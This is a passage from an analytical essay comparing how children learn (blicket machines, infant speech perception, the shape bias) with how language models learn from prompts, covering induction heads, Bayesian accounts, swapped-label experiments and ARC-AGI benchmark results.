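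In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers, Gopnik and a fourth co-author tested how readily children adopt an unusual theory. They used a box that lit up and played music when the right blocks, called "blickets", were on top of it. Adults tend to assume that one blicket is enough to set off such a machine. The researchers wanted to know whether a few demonstrations could convince people that it needed two.

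In the main comparison, 25 children, mostly aged four and five, and 28 university students saw two blocks set off the machine together, though neither block did so alone. Other groups saw single blocks set it off. Everyone then watched the same trials with three new blocks, D, E and F. D was tried alone three times and E once, and neither set off the machine. D and F together set it off twice, and all three together did so once. If one blicket is enough to set off the machine, F is a blicket and D is not. If the machine needs two, D is very probably a blicket as well.

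After the two-block demonstrations, 92% of the children said D was a blicket, but only 25% of the students did. When the researchers asked how to turn the machine on, 21 of the 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of the 28 students chose just one. Children who had seen single blocks work mostly rejected D, so the children weren't simply saying yes to everything. But they used the word fairly loosely. After the two-block demonstrations, 68% of the children also called E a blicket, though they had little evidence that it was.

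Lucas and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which describes how a belief should change with evidence. Applied to this machine, it becomes

odds of the two-block rule afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence under the two-block rule ÷ its probability under the one-block rule)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the demonstrations are 20 times as probable under the two-block rule as under the one-block rule. A student who starts with odds of 1 to 50 on the two-block rule ends with 20 to 50 and still thinks one block is enough, while a child who starts with odds of 1 to 4 ends with 20 to 4 and changes their mind. Both saw the same demonstrations and reasoned in the same way, but the child was less committed at the start. The experiment gives some support to this account. Children who saw no demonstrations also leaned towards the one-block rule, so they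 seem to share the adults' expectation but hold it less firmly.

Lucas and colleagues point out that the students were better at processing information than the children, so capacity can't explain why the children did better. But the students also knew far more about machines, which may have misled them. Children might have an advantage only because they have fewer preconceptions, or they might be more flexible in some deeper way. In Medical Xpress' *Preschoolers can outsmart college students at figuring out gizmos* (2014), Lucas called this "one big question". A later article on three such studies, *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)*, considers both explanations and adds that flexible young minds may be less efficient as a result. Gopnik (2017), in *When children are better learners than adults are*, reports the same pattern beyond university towns, among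 children in Peru and in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families.

The blicket study is also in tension with the case for core knowledge. Spelke attributes infants' fast learning to strong expectations, while Gopnik attributes preschoolers' fast learning to weak ones. They could both be right, if children have firm expectations about solid objects and are open-minded about unfamiliar machines. But then bias explains success in one case and failure in the other, so a theory of children's learning has to specify which expectations are strong and when. Lucas and colleagues accept that adults have the advantage in familiar situations, where a strong expectation is usually correct.

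### Learning from other people

Children usually hear language from someone who is with them. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) asked whether the speaker's presence matters for learning or only the sound. Between 6 and 12 months, infants become much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. The researchers tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds by exposing them to Mandarin.

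Infants came to the laboratory for 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. A Mandarin speaker sat about three feet away, read from children's books and played with toys, looked at the infants often and used their names. A control group had similar sessions in English. Ten infants completed the Mandarin sessions and the test, and 11 completed the English ones. The test used two Mandarin consonants that differ only in how soon they reach full loudness, after 30 or 100 milliseconds. Infants learned to turn their heads when the sound changed, with a mechanical toy as the reward for correct turns.

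The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where chance was 50%. After about five hours of Mandarin, the American infants' scores were statistically no different from those of infants in Taiwan, who had heard it all their lives. The effect had not faded in infants tested up to 12 days after their last session.

Kuhl and colleagues then recruited more nine-month-olds and replaced the visitor with recordings of the same speakers using the same books and toys. Fifteen infants completed the sessions with video and 13 with sound alone. They heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables on average, about 50 percent more than the infants with a live speaker had heard. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard only English.

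This experiment is the most striking evidence that more language is not always better for a child, but the infants may have learned less from the recordings because they paid less attention to them. On a five-point scale, their attention averaged 3.53 with the live Mandarin speakers, 2.79 with the video and 1.48 with the sound recording. However, they learned no more from the video than from the sound recording, even though they paid more attention to the video. A live speaker also looks at the toy they are naming, which may help an infant pick the name out of the sentence. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the groups were small.

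Kuhl and colleagues compare infants to songbirds. Young zebra finches usually need contact with an adult tutor to learn its song, but they can also learn from a recording if they press a key to play it. If infants are similar, taking part may be what matters, whether or not anyone else is present. Infants also do not always need a person to learn from. In the study of invented words, eight-month-olds learned from a loudspeaker in two minutes. Kuhl and colleagues think that this worked because the artificial speech was so simple, and that infants need more help with natural speech from several people.

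### Learning that changes the learner

In all these experiments the researchers decided what the child would see or hear, but at home children decide much of it for themselves, and their choices change as they grow. Even babies choose where to look. At the symposium covered in the MIT article, Rebecca Saxe, also at MIT, described a study in which 144 babies saw the same animated animals repeatedly, with an occasional new one. The babies looked longer at the new ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of efficient exploration.

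Linda Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, studies how each thing a child learns affects what the child can learn next. By age three, children usually assume that a new name for an object applies to other objects of the same shape. This "shape bias" narrows Quine's puzzle considerably, since a child who hears "cup" can ignore colour and material. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), Smith, Jones and colleagues tested whether children get the bias from learning names.

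They started with 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to show the bias reliably. For seven weeks, eight of them came in once a week to play with pairs of strange objects named "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The objects in each pair had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and everything else. During five minutes of play with each pair, the experimenter named each object at least ten times. The other eight children had no training.

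In week 8, the trained children picked a new object of the right shape for a familiar name 88% of the time, against 36% for the untrained group and 33% for guessing. A week later, the researchers used names and objects that were new to all the children. The trained children had learned a general rule about names from the four they were taught, and still chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the untrained group.

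The training also had an effect at home. Parents reported that over eight weeks the trained children began to say an average of 41.4 new names for objects, compared with 13.8 in the other group. The two groups did not differ in how many words of other kinds they learned.

Parents who watched the training might have started teaching more names at home. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with three groups of eight children. One group repeated the original training. Another learned names for objects that matched in colour or texture, so there was no single rule to find. A third played with the same-shape pairs but never heard a name for them. Only the first group applied the shape rule to new names, doing so 65% of the time, while the others stayed close to chance. By the end, the first group had also learned more object names at home than either other group. Parents in the colour-and-texture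 group had watched much the same naming games, so extra teaching at home probably doesn't explain the result.

The groups of eight were very small, and the parents supplied the word counts. Other psychologists think that Smith's school overstates the importance of shape, because preschoolers often rely on what an object is for when someone shows them a function that explains its structure. But the experiment gives an unusually complete account of a mechanism, in which a child learns individual names, notices that things with the same name have the same shape, and then expects this of names in general.

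This is meta-learning on a tiny scale, and it is what Branwen says happens in a large network. Smith and colleagues describe the processes as "rather ordinary". If they are right, a machine needs no special equipment to acquire a bias of this kind. Remarkably, the children needed only eight objects and a few hours of play, perhaps partly because someone had chosen the objects to make the pattern easy to see.

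In *Constructing language* (2026; online June 2025), Rowland, Westermann and colleagues extend this idea to language as a whole. In their constructivist framework, children build language from experience. The framework emphasises a brain ready for language, an environment that reaches several senses at once, active learning and a learner who keeps developing. A child who learns to crawl can reach new toys, and one who learns to point can draw an adult's attention to them, so each new skill brings different experiences and different talk.

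In *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, Rowland says that AI systems process data "but children really live it". The institute attributes the difference to how children learn rather than how much information they get. It also says that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language. That figure compares amounts of data, so it can't show which of the child's advantages is responsible. The framework that Rowland and her co-authors propose brings together existing evidence and doesn't include a new experiment that would separate those advantages.

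### Innateness and the limits of text

The advocates of these versions disagree most about what children are born with. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Language Acquisition* describes two broad camps in the study of grammar. Generativists think children work out rules very early, such as the rule that "the" comes before its noun, perhaps helped by innate knowledge that such words consistently go on one side of the noun. Most constructivists think even adults may have no such rules and may instead make new phrases by analogy with groups of remembered examples like "a dog" and "a cat".

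Smith and colleagues move furthest away from innateness. They write that for 20 years the favoured answer to Quine's puzzle had been that all children have built-in constraints on what a word can mean, and that their results suggest these constraints "may not be needed". They concede in a footnote that their training may depend on an existing ability to see shape as a separate property. Rowland's framework also assumes that the child's brain is prepared for language, so it is not a blank-slate theory. Everyone in this dispute agrees that infants start with something and have to learn their particular language. They disagree about whether the starting point contains knowledge, or only ways of learning and paying attention.

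If children learn quickly because of innate knowledge, some of their learning happened in advance, through evolution, and a language model must either get the same knowledge from its training data or have it built in. If they learn quickly because of simple learning processes and well-chosen experience, a neural network might be able to do the same. The weak point of today's models would then be the text they learn from, which making them larger does not change. The least nativist versions of the argument therefore leave the most room for a neural network to learn as children do, provided that its experience changes.

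It is also unclear how much knowledge about the world is missing from text. People know a great deal about places and events they have never seen because they have heard or read about them. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, call language an important source of knowledge about the world, and find it surprising that theories of human learning have made so little use of it. A model trained on text gets this knowledge too, since the text includes many descriptions of how objects fall and why people act as they do. A description of a falling cup is a poor substitute for dropping one, but it may still teach the model what to expect.

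Christiansen (2025) thinks the success of language models can be taken to show that a system can learn language from statistics alone, contrary to the old belief in innate linguistic constraints. But he also thinks human language learning is fundamentally interactive, and guided by feedback and social cues that models lack when they only predict text. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later ones. This is quite different from a conversation with a parent, but it means the fourth premise, which concerns text prediction, no longer describes all of a current model's training.

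The third premise also has a gap. In 2024, Doumen, Beuls and Van Eecke wrote in *Modelling constructivist language acquisition through syntactico-semantic pattern finding* that psychologists had documented in great detail how children build up a language, but that no faithful computer version of the mechanisms existed. Their own program supplies part of one by comparing sentences and their meanings, then turning the similarities and differences into a grammar. Terms like "active learning" and "social interaction" are still much less precise than this. Until someone can specify such a mechanism precisely enough to program it, it is hard to say what would show that a large language model has or lacks it.

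## Whether models learn from a prompt or recognise tasks they know

When GPT-3 succeeds at a task after ten examples, it may have learned the task from them, or it may have been trained on the task thousands of times in pretraining and used the examples only to identify which task the prompt called for. Brown and colleagues left this open. Researchers have been able to test this part of the dispute fairly directly, because they can rewrite a language model's training text and switch off parts of its network, which they can't do with a child.

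The difference determines what a few-shot score measures. If examples only identify a known task, an average over 42 benchmarks mostly measures how many tasks the pretraining text covered. A larger model would score higher because it had mastered more of them, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it would do on a task nobody had written about. Such scores would not be enough to support the capacity thesis, because people also cope with new tasks.

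### From recognition to learning

Most researchers now treat the question as one of degree. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work that separated task recognition, which can succeed even when the examples have wrong answers, from task learning, in which a model learns a link between inputs and answers that it did not learn in pretraining. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) adds composition as a middle case. If a robot already has one routine for putting objects in a left-hand bin and another for a right-hand bin, a demonstration may only show which routine to use. If the robot can sort by colour and can also follow an order, a demonstration may show that it has to do both at once, which is composition. The hardest case is a demonstration of a rule that the robot has never followed in any form.

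Learning from scratch goes beyond that, because the learner has nothing relevant to build on. The children who needed 85 trials to learn to say "red" may have come close to doing this, but probably no one can learn from scratch from only a few examples.

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model learned the task from the prompt or recognised one it already knew. Researchers have therefore looked for mechanisms inside models and changed the examples in prompts so that knowing the task is no longer enough to answer correctly.

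### Induction heads

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, a type of network built around components called attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head picks out certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue an earlier pattern. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token:

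1. At the word "sat", a head in an early layer records that the word before it was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a place where the recorded previous word is "cat", and finds "sat".
3. This later head, the induction head, makes "sat" more probable as the next word.

The same steps then lead from "sat" to "on" and through the rest of the sentence. They work equally well for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so an induction head does pick up something new from the prompt, but only which token followed which. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads also match words that are similar but not identical, and that this might explain most in-context learning.

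The researchers examined 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models suddenly became better at using context. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use context. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

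They also measured in-context learning in an unusual way, by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. They switched off different heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, as long as they kept another group, the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads badly reduced accuracy, more so in larger models.

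A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents a task, such as translating into French. Adding it to a model's activity can make the model do the task without any examples. This looks more like recognition than learning, since a short signal is enough to trigger an ability the model already has. But the vector might also carry a rule the model has just learned from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism. Their work contradicts the idea that induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models, although no model they tested was close to GPT-3's size.

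*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that a model can both recognise a task and learn from examples within one prompt. It describes some attention heads that identify the kind of task and others that use the examples to promote the right answer. When a prompt mixes two tasks, each task has its own set of answer-promoting heads.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

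The theory of Xie and colleagues gives recognition a mathematical form. A writer of a short biography keeps to one kind of content, so a model that predicts biographies well has to infer what kind of text it is in. The same inference works on a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. Written as a sum over possible tasks, their formula is

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

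The model averages the predictions it would make under each task it learned in training, weighting each prediction by how probable that task is given the prompt.

Suppose a model knows only two ways to complete "Marie Curie was", with a nationality or with an occupation. The numbers here are invented. Before seeing any examples, the model gives the nationality task a probability of 20%. "Polish" has an 80% probability of being the next word under that task and 10% under the occupation task, so its overall probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%.

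Placing "Albert Einstein was German" in front raises the odds on the nationality task from 1:4 to 2:1, because this example is eight times as probable under that task. The probability of "Polish" rises to 57%. A second example, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", raises the odds to 16:1 and the probability of "Polish" to 76%. The model had already learned Marie Curie's nationality, and the two examples made it more probable that the task was to state it.

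The odds in this calculation grow eightfold with each example, so a few examples are enough. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove more generally that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also conclude from a mathematical model that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

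These proofs are weaker evidence than they may seem. Xie and colleagues assume that the task in the prompt is among those in the pretraining data, so their theory cannot show whether a model could learn a new one. Calling the process "Bayesian" does not imply recognition either, because a learner whose prior covers every possible rule of some type can use the same formula to work out a rule it has never encountered. Whether a model can do this depends on whether its prior extends beyond the tasks in its training text.

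Some internal evidence supports the narrower version, at least in toy models. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. One of its heads averaged information from the whole sequence, and the output represented how probable each known process was, which is the second term in Xie's formula.

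Xie and colleagues also found in experiments with artificial text that models with more parameters learned better from prompts, even when their pretraining loss was the same. Greater size can therefore improve few-shot learning without lowering pretraining loss.

### Fitting a rule to the examples

Another line of research suggests that a transformer can run a small learning procedure while it processes a prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the rule has the form y = w × x. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, starts with a guess for w and repeatedly corrects it:

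new w = w + 0.1 × Σ (y − w × x) × x

If w starts at 0, the first correction raises it to 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2), or 1.5. The next two bring it to 2.25 and about 2.63, and it gradually approaches 3. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) is one of several studies arguing that a transformer can make similar corrections in its temporary activity, without changing its parameters.

This would be real learning, since the procedure works for any value of w, including values absent from the training data, though only if the rule has the expected form. The evidence that trained models do this is also limited. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that researchers had shown how to choose weights that make a transformer perform gradient descent on such problems, but needed more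 experiments to show that training produces those weights.

### Random and swapped labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong examples should mislead it. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They gave six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets, scores usually fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did much better with randomly labelled examples than with none.

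Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and removing the pairing of texts with labels made the examples almost useless. The models apparently needed examples of the kind of text, the possible answers and the format, but could mostly match texts to answers without being shown how. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt in a strict sense, but did learn in the looser sense of adapting to its texts and format.

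But random labels contain no rule to learn. A person who knew what a favourable review was would probably also disregard them as mistakes, so this experiment shows that models often don't need the labels, but not that they can't use them. The averages also hide exceptions. On one set of financial news, the model GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels.

A better test swaps the labels consistently, so that every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) did this with 16 examples of each label but scored answers against the true labels, so a model would score well above 50% if it ignored the swap and well below 50% if it adopted it. The result depended on model size. Small models' accuracy barely changed, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model,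 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every original answer, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%.

OpenAI's models differed in training as well as size, so Google's PaLM gives a cleaner comparison. Its three versions had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and the same training data. The larger versions followed the swapped labels more, so their accuracy fell, to as low as 31%. However, size alone was not sufficient, since the original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing.

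Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than chance, while the largest scored well above it. Instruction tuning made models better at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, but less likely to follow swapped labels.

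Later studies qualify the role of size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight more recent models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified film reviews with 92.5% accuracy under normal labels and 47.4% under swapped ones, so it neither kept its old answers nor adopted the new rule. With only two labels, no answer can be both true and consistent with the swapped labels, so Krishna Kumar's main finding, that the models never gave such an answer, would hold for any model. The accuracy figures are still informative, though most of the models had instruction tuning and all saw fewer examples than the models in Wei's study.

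*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters, some of them not transformers, benefited from examples with swapped labels on tasks whose answers depend on the text in the prompt. So the ability to follow a reversed rule depends on the task as well as the model's size.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, can still work when prompting does not. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to say whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, but with the answers swapped, so that "no" meant they did and "yes" meant they did not. The model did very badly with prompting alone and much better after fine-tuning.

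However, a model that doesn't follow swapped labels may still have worked out the rule and treated it as irrelevant to the question. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests for the opposite mistake, applying a rule where it is irrelevant. Its prompts contain examples of a made-up rule followed by a question about reality, and a model gets credit for not applying the rule.

### Training data that produce in-context learning

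Nobody designed GPT-3 to learn from prompts, so something in its training must have encouraged this ability. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause in the statistics of text. Words come in bursts. A character's name may occur hundreds of times in one novel and nowhere else, so a reader gains more by looking back a few pages than by memorising the name. Most words are also rare, and many change meaning with context.

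The researchers imitated these properties with handwritten characters from many alphabets. A transformer was given eight characters with their labels and had to label a ninth. During training, each character kept the same label, so the network could either memorise it or find it among the eight. In the test, the characters were new and their labels arbitrary, so the network could label the ninth correctly only by using the eight examples.

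Networks learned to use earlier examples when characters came in bursts and when there were many different characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Giving each character several possible labels also helped. These results offer a plausible reason why training on ordinary text produces few-shot learning, even though the text isn't designed to teach it.

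Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, did not learn to look back when trained on the same data. However, Xie and colleagues had found in-context learning in recurrent networks trained on their artificial text. The transformer design seems to make in-context learning easier to acquire, but it is not necessary.

Chan's network still did the same kind of labelling in the test as in training. Raventós and colleagues asked more precisely whether a transformer can go beyond the tasks in its training data. Each of their tasks was a set of eight hidden weights. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and an answer:

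y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The researchers varied the number of different tasks in pretraining and compared the model with two ideal methods. One is given the training tasks and, like the model in the Marie Curie example, relies more on those that fit the prompt better. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples and works for any task of this form.

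With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased, it behaved more like ridge regression, and a threshold appeared between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model behave more like the first method again. Above it, more sequences brought the model closer to ridge regression, which let it solve tasks it had never seen, even though relying on the list would have given a lower training loss.

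This is the clearest evidence that pretraining can produce learning rather than recognition, but it only partly supports the capacity thesis. In small networks, adding layers or making them wider raised the threshold, since a larger network can memorise more tasks before it has to generalise. In the larger network, extra width made no difference. More parameters alone, or more data of the same kind, could therefore delay the move to a general method. The training data also had to become more varied. The new tasks were all weighted sums, and Raventós and colleagues admit it is unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text.

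Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar transition when they changed the variety of tasks in a different way. With enough variety, transformers trained on only part of the space of tasks generalised to all of it. The rules were again mostly linear, though the researchers saw the same pattern in some nonlinear problems.

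*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the transition much as Branwen explained the shift from memorised sums to a general procedure, and its formula predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three simple settings. It also describes a reversal that Branwen's argument leaves out. With an intermediate number of tasks, the network first learned the general method and then lost it, because memorising the tasks gives a lower training loss, and after enough training this outweighed the greater complexity of memorising them. The more varied the tasks, the longer the general method lasted. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that even kernel regression, a simpler method that does not learn its own features, can solve such problems in context and eventually memorise the training tasks.

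### People and transformers with the same training data

If the other-means thesis is right, the training data that push a transformer towards memorising or generalising might affect people quite differently. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave the same kind of task to 530 people and to very small, two-layer transformers.

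On each trial, people saw seven images and seven digits arranged alternately in a ring, with another image in the centre. They had to type the digit that went with the central image, and then found out the right answer. The digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring, but nobody told them this. They could discover the rule or memorise each image's digit.

The researchers varied how often each image came up. In a Zipfian distribution, which roughly describes word frequencies, an item's frequency is proportional to

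1 ÷ rank^α

When α is 0, all items are equally common. The most common item appears twice as often as the second when α is 1, and accounts for 92% of trials when α is 4. After training, some tests used new images, so that only the rule would help, while others put a familiar image in the centre with unfamiliar ones around it, so that only memory would. Guessing would score 10%.

| Training | Test | People | Transformers |
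|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | Rule | 85.7% | about 100% |
| | Memory | 7.3% | chance |
| α = 4 | Rule | 17.0% | about 10% |
| | Memory | 97.4% | near 100% |

Both people and transformers switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1, and very few managed both. Chan and colleagues had found that a larger transformer could do both at that value, so the best balance seems to depend on the network or the task. In this experiment, more people and transformers learned both the rule and the labels when half the central images came from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one. With that mixture, 34% of people and about 62% of transformers did so.

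The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied images first and repetitive ones later did better on the rule than people who had the reverse order, and remembered the labels equally well. Transformers did not benefit from either order, because they forgot their first strategy as they learned the second. This fits the developmental psychologists' emphasis on how one stage of learning prepares for the next. It isn't obvious that more parameters would fix the forgetting, but the experiment can't rule it out, because its networks had far less capacity than a language model.

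In a final experiment, 40 people used a mouse to move a small clear window over a blurred screen. Those trained with α = 0 typically found the matching image and then moved to its digit. The transformer used the same two operations, linking each image to its digit and searching for a match, which together form an induction head. The participants were not children and the rule was very simple, but the results count against any version of the other-means thesis on which people and transformers must respond to examples in fundamentally different ways.

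### Where different tasks fall

Translating text and classifying film reviews mostly involve recognising a known task. Pretraining text contains a lot of both, so a prompt mainly has to specify the language, the format or the possible answers. High few-shot scores on such tasks are therefore mostly evidence of broad training.

The "foo" and "bar" test requires composition, because the model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones but has to attach new names to them. GPT-3's invented words and its puzzle with symbols between letters probably also belong here. Swapped labels are harder to classify, because a model might be learning a new link, or it might be recognising the familiar instruction to give the opposite answer and combining it with a familiar task. Larger models often did better with swapped labels, whichever explanation is right. Researchers can also train a network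 specifically to combine familiar parts in new ways.

In the regression problems and the three-step rule, the model or person also has to work out something specific from the examples, but training still provides the general form of the solution. Much the same may be true of the four-year-olds with the blicket machine. Nobody can say whether they invented the two-block rule on the spot or recognised it from other machines that need two things at once. The distinction between learning and recognition therefore doesn't clearly separate children from models.

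Large models have more trouble when a prompt contains a substantial body of new knowledge. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts containing knowledge that models could not have acquired in pretraining. In February 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this score does not show what current models can do. Some of the tasks also involve long, complicated material, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the model could not learn from it. Puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI isolate learning better, because each has only a few small examples of a rule chosen to be unfamiliar.

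## Few-shot performance on deliberately unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet created the ARC puzzles in 2019, when he was an engineer at Google, because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, since its developers can always buy more skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his definition is

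intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the learner starts with, experience is what it has taken in since, and generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations differ from that experience. If two learners reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needed half as much prior knowledge and experience counts as twice as intelligent. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest program that could do a job, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing a test than for scoring one.

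A fair comparison between people and machines has to hold priors equal. People can't set aside what they are born with, so Chollet designed the puzzles to assume only core knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. If infants learn some of this core knowledge, as several psychologists believe, that part counts as experience in the formula.

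Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style. B is a blue cell, G is grey and the dots are empty.

```
Example 1
    . . . . G        . . . . G
    . B . . G   →    . . . B G
    . . . . G        . . . . G

Example 2
    . B . . .        . . . . .
    . . . . .   →    . B . . .
    G G G G G        G G G G G

Test
    G . . . .
    G . . . .   →    ?
    G . . B .
```

In the first example, the blue cell moves two places right, and in the second it moves one place down. Both times it stops against the grey strip. The rule that fits both examples is that blue slides towards grey until they touch, so in the test it should slide two places left. Someone who expects solid things to stop at walls will see this almost immediately. Real ARC puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours, and the solver has to get every cell right.

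Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how much the test puzzles differed from the public ones, or shown that a good score predicts anything outside ARC.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs contests on the puzzles. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried its private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Most people do worse. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2025) collected attempts at the 800 public puzzles from more than 1,700 people, and the average score on the harder half was about 64%.

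The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, need several steps of reasoning and take a person about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Every puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary testers. ARC Prize gives an average human score of 60%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it isn't clear which puzzles this average covers.

| Puzzles | Date | System | Score | What was new |
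|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | Search through hand-written operations |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Larger-scale pretraining |
| | 2024 | Contest entry | 53.5% | Training on each puzzle's examples |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7–87.5% | Reasoning before answering |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| | November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | Artificial puzzles, training on each puzzle |
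| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Stronger reasoning model |
| | December 2025 | System built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Repeated checking and revision |
| | December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | |

The scores come from different hidden sets, so small differences between them mean little. Current models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. The 3% score for o3 on ARC-AGI-2 is from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the December 2025 figures are from ARC Prize (2025), and the latest figure is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

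Larger models alone made very little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet noted in December 2024 that four years of scaling, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, had raised the score by only five points. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the benchmark, reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It concludes that these models can only memorise and interpolate. That seems too strong, because small transformers have learned to solve regression tasks absent from their training, but the scores are evidence against the view that pretraining is enough.

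The first big improvement came from test-time training. Before answering, the system briefly trains on the puzzle's examples, often with rotated or recoloured copies. This is fine-tuning on a few examples rather than in-context learning.

Scores then improved with reasoning models, which write out and check many tentative steps before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, so reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

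Training on similar puzzles is the hardest cause to rule out. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. NVARC openly used artificial puzzles with a model of only 4 billion parameters. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models had also trained on such material, deliberately or not. As evidence, it quotes Gemini 3 calling the number 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the standard ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The quote shows that Gemini 3 knew the format, but not how much that knowledge helped its score.

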